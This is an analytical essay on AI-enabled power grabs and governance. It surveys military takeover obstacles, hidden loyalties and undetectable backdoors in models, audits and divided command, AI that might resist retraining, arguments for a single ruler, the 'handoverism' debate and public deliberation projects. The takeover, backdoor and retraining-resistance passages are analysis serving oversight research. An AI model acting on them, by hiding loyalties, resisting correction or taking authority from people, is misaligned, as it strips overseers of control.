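Almost everything in Dickens's argument depends on the army losing. To support that claim, Dickens relies on other writers' reasons for thinking that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. Those reasons, and the objections to them, apply equally well to an obedient superintelligence.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) makes several of those objections. Steckler once commanded a US army company and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases in about 80 foreign countries and territories. Most of their equipment has no internet connection, and people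 guard and operate it. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and someone still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

Steckler also doubts that the armed forces will hand control to AI quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but argues that overcoming all of them would take long enough for people to become more alert to the danger.

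Steckler writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, the online post that introduced Forethought's report, says that the ways a person could seize power with AI carry over largely "like-for-like" to AI takeover. Most of the obstacles Steckler describes should therefore also apply to people, though how strongly they apply depends on who is trying to seize power.

One of his conditions is that the AI must want power. A machine might not, but many people have wanted to rule a country, so this condition gives almost no reason to rule out a human power grab.

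His description of the armed forces suggests that a company leader would have great difficulty taking control by force. A chief executive commands no soldiers and could not hack a rifle or a helicopter that has no internet connection. He would have to build weapons in secret, or wait for the army to buy autonomous weapons and then gain control of them. Three of the four military routes that Forethought describes require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons, so slow procurement would delay them.

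The existing military is much less of an obstacle to a head of government, who already commands it. He would need a small force near the capital and confusion everywhere else, because hardly any of the troops at the 750 overseas bases could reach the capital in time to matter. If he could automate a few units first, he would choose the ones that guard parliament and the broadcasters. Soldiers in the other units could still refuse to obey him or use their weapons against him. That is a real deterrent, and Steckler's evidence suggests that it will last for years. But it would not stop a leader who took over gradually through the courts, the tax office and the electoral commission, because he would never have to ask the army for anything unusual.

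Steckler's examples of slow change also come largely from peacetime. The United States, whose cavalry still had horses in early 1942, built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944. Forethought thinks armies are most likely to deploy autonomous weapons without proper safeguards during a war. Cotra thinks every country's military could eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

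How much the obstacles reduce the chance of a successful power grab depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a power grab requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. But an AI capable enough to complete one step may well be able to complete the others. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to 80%, the overall chance is about 20%. Dickens in effect assumes that superintelligence makes every step easy, while Steckler treats the steps as mostly separate problems, some of which greater intelligence cannot speed up.

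Steckler has the better evidence about current armed forces. He gives good reason to think that a company's sudden attempt to seize power would fail in the next few years, even with AI much better than today's. Dickens could still be right about a later period when robots have replaced soldiers, but "default" is too strong for an outcome that requires governments to automate their armies and let one person command them.

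### Could a determined leader remove the safeguards?

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but still thinks they would help, partly because most leaders are opportunists. A chief executive who would never spend years plotting might take over a country if he could do it by typing an instruction. Removing a safeguard also takes effort and may attract attention, especially if the safeguard is easy to keep and the leader has no good excuse for dropping it.

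The most ambitious safeguard is AI that obeys the law even when its owner tells it not to. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must refuse orders that are plainly criminal. This would restore much of the protection a country loses when AI replaces people who might refuse such orders. AI could be better than a human official in one respect, because it would have no use for the promised presidential pardon that may lead an official to break the law.

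It is hard for an AI to decide what the law requires when people disagree about it, as they would in a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers three approaches. The AI could try to work out what the people who wrote a rule intended, but they might have had intentions that the text doesn't reveal. It could do whatever a court or committee decided, but a court that robot soldiers always obeyed could stage a coup, whereas today's army would probably ignore the US Supreme Court if it claimed the powers of Congress and the president. Or the AI could interpret the text itself, but then a single unnoticed loophole might be enough to allow a coup. Forethought does not choose between these approaches. Its firmest recommendation is to put enormous effort into testing AI on strange and unlikely cases before anyone relies on it.

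A leader may also be able to take control legally. Davidson (2026) warns in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* that legal orders can produce intolerable outcomes, and one of his hard cases is a conflict between obeying lawful orders and preventing the concentration of power. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the police had arrested many of the Communist members or driven them into hiding. An AI official who accepted that vote as valid would have enforced most of what the government went on to order.

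A company leader could try to remove the safeguard by retraining the model. To make this harder, Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of training, that several people review the code, and that no single person can access a version without safeguards. A chief executive whom no one can dismiss could abolish these rules. The employees who apply them would probably see him do it, but once he no longer needed those employees, he could act alone.

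The AI could refuse to be retrained for an illegal purpose, which Davidson treats as another hard case. If it always accepts retraining, the person in charge can remove the safeguard at any time, but if it sometimes resists, engineers may be unable to correct a model that has misunderstood the law.

A head of government would find it harder to retrain a model built by a private company, as long as the company controlled the training and had agreed the rules in a contract. The leader could instead look for another supplier or change the law that the AI follows. Legislators could require every supplier to build law-following AI, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values raises free speech problems under the First Amendment. Setting the requirement in government contracts would probably be easier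 to defend, because any customer can specify what it is buying.

Independent audits are meant to find hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An auditor therefore needs to see how a developer made a model as well as what the model does. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal.

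The easiest way for a company leader to defeat an audit is to refuse it or limit what the auditors see. He usually has the right to do this now, because the White House accord is voluntary. If a law guaranteed access, he would have to fool the auditors instead, which is harder. He might succeed if his AI were far better than theirs, or if they relied on his AI to do the audit.

A developer can take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and store it with several outside organisations, which can later use it to check whether anyone has altered the model. This is cheap and would be difficult for a leader to undo, but it would not reveal a loyalty that the model already had when the fingerprint was taken.

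A head of government can also weaken an audit by classifying the project as secret, cutting the auditing agency's budget or appointing a friend to run the agency. Auditors would be harder to control if they answered to the legislature and members of every major party were entitled to see their reports. Auditors from allied countries would be even harder to control, but few governments would let foreigners examine their weapons.

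Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit the damage if one of them had a hidden loyalty. No supplier would have enough machines to take over, and systems from different companies could monitor one another. This works only if the suppliers are truly independent. If five weapons makers all used the same company's AI to design their robots, that company could have put the same hidden loyalty into all of them. The robots could also share security flaws.

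A company leader could not easily stop the government from using several AI suppliers, because the government decides what it buys. He could undermine the arrangement by making systems so much better than his competitors' that generals wanted only his. A head of government could quickly end the arrangement by order, much as Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic. A court might take weeks to block such an order, which would be too late to stop a coup that took a day. A legal minimum number of suppliers would slow him down, because only the legislature could change it.

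Dividing command of autonomous weapons addresses the route to power that heads of government are best placed to exploit. Forethought describes two ways to do this. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to persuade many people to use a large force, as he must now. Alternatively, a large force could act together only with the approval of several senior officials, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising.

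The value of joint approval depends on who the officials are. Suppose four officials must agree, and each has a 30% chance of going along with an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is less than 1%. If the president has chosen four loyalists who each have a 90% chance of agreeing, it is 66%. Presidents can often choose who holds these posts. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and his defence secretary removed the top lawyers of the army and air force. The president had the legal power to make these changes, as would a future president with worse intentions. Officials with fixed terms whom the president could not dismiss alone would give much better protection.

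Armies also dislike divided command because it is slow. The United States gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike because there might be only minutes to respond. People will make the same argument for autonomous weapons that fight faster than humans can consult each other, and a leader who wants sole control will be able to make it sincerely.

A company leader doesn't decide how the army divides command, but he could bypass that division by making the military's AI secretly loyal to him. Forethought suggests fitting autonomous weapons with an off-switch that the AI cannot override. Someone would have to hold the switch, and an enemy who stole it could disarm the country, so the switch too would need several keyholders.

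A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagines that some rulers who take the danger of a coup seriously might respond by putting their own allies in charge of the AI companies, so that any coup would be by their side. Forethought hopes instead that leaders will support strong safeguards because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reasoning appeals most to people who expect to lose an election some day, and it gets weaker once one person has a clear lead.

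In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have several separate security forces. But creating a new rival force can provoke existing officers into attempting a coup before they lose their position. This suggests that legislators would do better to divide command of autonomous weapons before the army has many of them than to take control away from someone who already has it.

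## Is control better held by a few people, by many or by the AI itself?

Safeguards against a power grab are worth having only if control by one person or a small group would be worse than the alternatives. Some people who study AI risk doubt that it would be. A few would rather have one person command superintelligence than a million people, and others would trust a well-designed AI more than anyone who might command it.

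### The case for one ruler

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) gives the fullest defence of concentrated control. Herd wrote it during an exchange on the forum LessWrong with the pseudonymous cousin_it, who expects a future under such control to be terrible. Herd would prefer to slow down or pause AI development, but he thinks this is unlikely. He also thinks the first very powerful AI systems will probably obey whoever instructs them. Under those conditions, he argues that as few people as possible should have one.

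Part of his case is that a rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while an AI that can invent weapons and build better AI could give its owner more and more. If millions of people had one, their safety would depend on finding a defence against every weapon those AIs could invent, from tailored viruses to tiny assassination drones. The alternative is to monitor every computer and factory, but whoever did this would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

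If each person with a superintelligence had a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.001% with ten people and 63% with a million. These figures assume that nobody could stop an attack. The danger would be much smaller if the other AIs could usually detect and block one. Each extra team racing to build a superintelligence also adds to the risk of accidentally creating a misaligned one. Herd says that without this risk he would be undecided between concentrated control and wide access.

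Herd also argues that absolute power might make a ruler kinder, writing that "secure power probably purifies." He thinks rulers have done most of their harm because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed. Most kings risked death or torture if they lost power. The Soviet party chief of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that the region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled its farms. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself and would have an adviser that knew the truth. Herd expects that most such rulers would rethink their beliefs and become better people over decades or centuries of safety.

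Herd thinks one person's control would have a 90–99% chance of leading to a good or very good future. He admits this is guesswork, since no ruler has ever had secure and unlimited power. His longest historical example is Russian serfdom. He thinks the nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic, though he says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

Historical evidence is hard to interpret here because power and temptation usually come together. Leopold II had to work with a parliament as Belgium's constitutional monarch, but not as ruler of the Congo, which he owned personally until 1908. His agents there killed, mutilated and starved people to collect rubber. He did far worse where nobody could stop him, but he also had more to gain there, so Herd can blame greed instead of power.

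A commenter on Herd's essay replies that greed is no excuse, because almost everyone could profit from hurting someone weaker, and good people are those who don't. Herd answers that a superintelligence would remove profit as a motive. That may be true of land and labour, but rulers also want things that wealth can't buy, such as admiration or a country that shares their religion. If a ruler wants everyone to worship as he does and some people refuse, no amount of wealth can satisfy both sides.

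Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. Whoever gained control of superintelligence would have just won one of the fiercest such competitions ever. Herd relies on the AI adviser to improve that person afterwards. He thinks the AI would flatter a ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember having asked. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders surround themselves with sycophants, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits could lead a ruler to request a sycophantic AI.

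Mistakes could also last much longer. When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. A ruler with superintelligence might live for centuries, or leave AI systems to enforce his wishes after his death. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a horrible one minus 1,000, because nobody could end it. The expected value of one of these people taking control is then 89 at a 1% risk and minus 10 at a 10% risk. Herd could reply that a war between people with rival superintelligences would be worse.

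### What do more people add?

Elections can correct mistakes that good advice can't. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that famines do not happen in functioning democracies, partly because a free press reports hunger early and politicians who ignore it lose office. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. A superintelligence could do what the press does and tell an unelected ruler exactly who was hungry, but the ruler would not lose office for ignoring them.

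Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people should share power if the aim is to make the future as good as possible. In its model, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who would use most of their resources to do as much good as they could. Some are rivals, who also want vast resources but for goals incompatible with the bodhisattvas', such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Most are easygoing, and want a pleasant life in our own galaxy but don't much care what happens in distant ones.

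The easygoing majority would leave most of the universe to the other two groups. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

B ÷ (B + R)

A single ruler is very unlikely to be a bodhisattva, and each extra powerholder is another chance to include one. But each is also another chance to include a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything if they could. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer. The expected share of the possible value is then:

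| People sharing power | If destroyers can't act alone | If one destroyer ruins everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | Almost 0% |

Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much. Combining this model with others, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out factors such as the unfairness of concentrated power.

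Another model concerns trade between value systems. Suppose each ruler mainly wants monuments to himself, but cares a thousandth as much about a shared project, such as saving endangered species. None of them would fund it alone. But if 2,000 rulers each gave up one monument to fund it, each would lose the value of one monument and gain the value of two (2,000 ÷ 1,000). More generally, if people value the shared project at a fraction *m* of their own projects, everyone gains only when more than 1/*m* of them take part. Someone would have to enforce the deal, because each ruler would do better if only the others contributed.

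A lone ruler also has no equals to argue with. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such arguments to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, as long as they talk to one another and don't surround themselves with flatterers. This directly challenges Herd, who expects one person to improve with an AI adviser and critics who have no power over that person.

The numbers are very uncertain. Forethought estimates that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, but people who seized power together would probably have a lot in common. A hundred colleagues from one AI company might bring few views that one of them alone would not.

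Even a million powerholders would be only about one person in 8,000. If good outcomes were all that mattered, an aristocracy of that size might be enough. The case for including everyone therefore depends heavily on the idea that people have a right to a say in decisions that govern their lives, even if others would decide better. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can see. A state that let only one person in 8,000 vote would fail that test.

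Dickens considers giving everyone their own AI a poor plan, though better than many others. Superintelligent systems with different goals might go to war, take revenge, or threaten torture to extract concessions and sometimes carry out the threat. He sees a 1–10% chance that his idea of sharing AI gradually would overcome developers' reluctance to share. Gradual sharing would also need an international agreement, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down data centres. He doubts this would be any easier than agreeing not to build dangerous AI at all, which he would prefer.

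Most of these dangers come from giving many people their own superintelligence to command. Letting them vote on what a shared system may do is much safer, because no voter could use it alone. Similarly, Americans elect the president who commands their nuclear weapons, but individual voters cannot launch them. Herd himself says that a small group in control of superintelligence would be much better if a democratic process directed it.

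Dickens also raises the problem that liberal rights protect only those who can claim them, and voting does not solve it. Factory-farmed chickens will never have their own AI assistants, and digital minds might be equally helpless if AI systems ever become conscious. Such beings depend on the kindness of whoever holds power, whether one person or everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who takes up their cause. In 1822, for example, Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle after a determined campaign by one of its members, Richard Martin. But most rich democracies still allow factory farming.

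### Should people hand control to AI?

Some people would prefer to give the AI the final say. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. The appeal is that an AI with good values of its own would refuse a human ruler's monstrous orders, which an obedient AI would carry out. It could also prevent wars without putting any person or country in charge of the rest.

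This view, often called handoverism, became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, but he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic responded that Amodei has repeatedly argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

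Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views on the latter. He also thought there might need to be limits on how independently AI builds its successors.

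In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

None of these executives publicly defends a general handover, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. But people might still lose control without anyone arguing for it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over from people as the driving force in society. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject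 the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that every alternative to a handover that he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either at least as bad or too unstable to last.

Others doubt Amodei's assurances. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover to AI, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build the technology at all. Amodei has suggested that several elected governments might oversee it jointly, but said that arranging this would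 be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as next year.

### Can people judge a government they can't understand?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds. Most people may be unable to follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a diligent reader could. If people gave some authority to a superintelligence, perhaps nobody could follow its reasons.

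Rost tests a fairly modest arrangement. A superintelligence that tries to do its job has authority over one limited matter, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers. They can suspend or replace the AI, and must regularly decide whether to renew its mandate. Rost applies six tests:

- **Legitimacy:** can people assess and accept the reasons for its decisions?
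- **Accountability:** can someone make it explain itself and impose penalties?
- **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down?
- **Non-domination:** can people effectively contest what it does?
- **Subsidiarity:** does it handle only what lower levels of government can't?
- **Resilience:** can the rest of the system survive its failure?

The arrangement fails four of the tests because the AI is so much more capable than people. Better design might help with subsidiarity and resilience. For instance, independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another. Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because existing theories don't explain how people could accept reasons they can't follow or contest an authority far more capable than they are.

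Legislators can check a central bank by seeing whether inflation is on target, questioning the bank's governor and helping to choose the next one. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, they could all fail together, because each depends on someone being able to tell whether the system is doing a good job.

In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, even though its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and would not let it determine sentences. Disclosure would make a program like COMPAS understandable, but it would not help if human minds couldn't follow the reasoning. Even a program that predicted perfectly would not, for that reason alone, have the right to decide who goes to prison. The philosopher David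 Estlund calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

People sometimes accept an authority they don't understand because it has a good record. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A patient can compare surgeons' survival rates without understanding surgery. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI government, but warns that a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people use to judge it.

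Handing control to an AI differs in two ways from letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers, a comparison that supporters of a handover often make. Everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and regulators can count them, but people disagree about what good government is. A system that ran the police and the courts would also be much harder to suspend than a driverless taxi service. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks.

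Rost addresses the objection that tests drawn from democratic theory are bound to reject an AI ruler. Existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which suggests that the tests are not simply rigged against AI. Still, a supporter of handing control to an AI could reject the tests and say that good outcomes matter more than reasons people can follow.

Herd's human ruler would face the same difficulty with his superintelligent adviser. If he couldn't judge its reasoning, following its advice would come close to handing it control. But if he ignored the advice, he would lose the wisdom that was supposed to make him a good ruler.

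### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose a woman called Ingrid commands the world's only superintelligence. Everyone has a comfortable home, excellent health care and no need to work. Newspapers mock her, and she sometimes takes their advice. But nobody could remove her, or resist her if she became cruel.

Herd would probably call this a good future, because he judges futures largely by whether the people in them would approve. The answer is less clear under Forethought's model, because if Ingrid is easygoing, everyone could live well while almost all of the universe's potential went to waste.

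Republican philosophers such as Pettit would object even if Ingrid wasted nothing, because her subjects live at her mercy. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives, whether or not anyone uses it, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. Ingrid's subjects would count as free only on the more familiar view that freedom is the absence of interference.

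The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, if Ingrid will certainly never interfere, her power makes nobody less free. But a ruler who can't be removed has a very long time to change. If her chance of becoming a tyrant is 0.1% each year, the total chance is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% but halves every year, as it might if Herd is right that security makes rulers kinder, the total never exceeds 0.2%. Nobody has evidence from a ruler like Ingrid to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

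Replacing Ingrid with an equally kind AI would not end the domination if nobody could remove the AI either. It would be different if the AI let people dismiss it, but a superintelligence that did so would be accepting limits it could overcome. Rost compares this to ancient Rome, which appointed dictators for up to six months in emergencies. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But other Romans could have punished him for staying, and a superintelligence might face no such threat. If people could reliably dismiss it, they would have delegated a job to it and kept control themselves, which is close to the distinction Amodei draws.

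If 10,000 people ruled in Ingrid's place, they could restrain one another, but the other eight billion would still have no way to remove them. Giving everyone a vote would let people remove their rulers, but it would leave animals at people's mercy, and a permanent majority could still dominate a minority. To protect minorities, Pettit also wants courts and other ways for people to contest decisions.

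Control by everyone therefore best meets the standard of non-domination. A few people could still operate the superintelligence, as long as the public kept the power to dismiss them. Making that power effective is hard, but Ingrid could try by letting an elected assembly order the superintelligence to stop obeying her. She might refuse for fear that the assembly would choose someone cruel, and Herd's 1–10% risk of a horrible ruler gives her some reason to worry. But she would then be risking everyone's future on her own judgment that she is the safer choice, and if she were wrong, nobody could correct her.

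## What happens when members of the public deliberate about AI?

If everyone is to have a say over superintelligence, it matters what people want once they have had a chance to learn about AI. Since 2023, universities, nonprofits and AI companies have consulted thousands of people to find out. Participants mostly accepted AI as long as it follows firm rules and people make the important decisions. But organisers usually asked about chatbots or specific regulations, and companies changed little as a result.

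### A poll in America and an assembly in Switzerland

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on AI regulation in October 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants, while a scandal in the news raised it from 50% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation would then account for about 7 of the 12 points.

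The lab's summary gives no figures for how opinions changed. Any results for Colorado alone would be rough, since a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Participants discussed Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which was about programs that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. It was not about chatbots or superintelligence. The act was broad and applied to any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Colorado narrowed it in 2026, within a year of the participants' discussion. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the federal pressure on the state, which included an executive order critical of the act and a lawsuit that led to a pause in enforcement.

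A Swiss citizens' assembly in November 2025 had a much wider subject. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the members were chosen. The centre, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the selection with help from the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted to match the population.

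Fewer than 3% of the people who received a letter volunteered. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves firmly on the political right (7% against 11%). The weighted lottery reduced some of these differences, but it could not supply the views of people unwilling to spend two weekends discussing AI.

Members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for their discussions. They then chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals without using AI. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term funding for research, help for people changing careers, labels for work made by humans, stronger copyright and more action against cybercrime. They also wanted people to be free not to use AI. The members presented the proposals "in the hope that they will be well received", but nobody was obliged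 to act on them.

The members raised the control of AI even though it was not one of the five issues. In their closing message, they described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on its ability to make decisions on its own. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate its development strictly. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities.

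A university AI centre ran the assembly, and one of the assembly's requests was for research funding. Members may well have come up with this request on their own, but it would be more convincing if the organiser had nothing to gain from it.

### Would people let AI decide?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI, runs online surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants also vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Specialists in the field helped shape the questions.

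About half of respondents (49.7%) wanted AI to help them understand community decisions but wanted to make the decisions themselves. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Even if AI made more accurate decisions than people, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Most of these people still did not want AI to decide, which suggests that they distinguish between expertise and authority, as Estlund does. One of the most widely endorsed explanations was that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected. This is evidence against a handover to AI, but it is not strong evidence about the world as a whole, because the project recruited respondents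 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35.

Nearly half of respondents also said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would not change anything. AI companies' record of consultations lends some support to that belief.

### What have AI companies done with public input?

*Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* (Malkin and Alnemr) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In the best-known early example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. Participants voted on 21 sample rules written by the organisers and added more than 1,100 statements of their own. The organisers used Polis, software that groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support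 in every group.

Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias than the staff's model in all nine categories tested and performed about as well at language and mathematics.

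The model trained on the public's principles was an experiment and never became a product. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is the clearest case of public deliberation changing a frontier developer's product. Anthropic still set the question, decided how to turn votes into principles, and chose which principle to adopt.

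In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's method. Members of the public first discussed a subject online, and software picked out points on which different groups agreed. GPT-4 turned these points into policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote.

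The team did this three times, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The process took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Between 75% and 81% supported the resulting guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every age group, religion, race and political party that the team measured. High support is partly to be expected, because the method discards whatever divides people, but the result shows that cost is not a good reason to avoid consulting the public.

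In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI made some changes to the document and rejected others. For example, it would not let its models tailor political messages to particular groups, because of the risk of mass manipulation. That was probably wise, but it shows that the public was only advising OpenAI.

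*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford's lab in October 2023. In the poll, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Meta held a second forum on chatbots in 2024.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) cites the reporting as a reminder that small groups still set the rules for AI behind closed doors. Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, helped run Meta's forums, which had not prevented a rule that almost any member of the public would have rejected.

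The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's next project involved several companies, which its *People Shaping AI* lists as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta was the only one of the five American frontier developers to take part. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some answered participants' questions.

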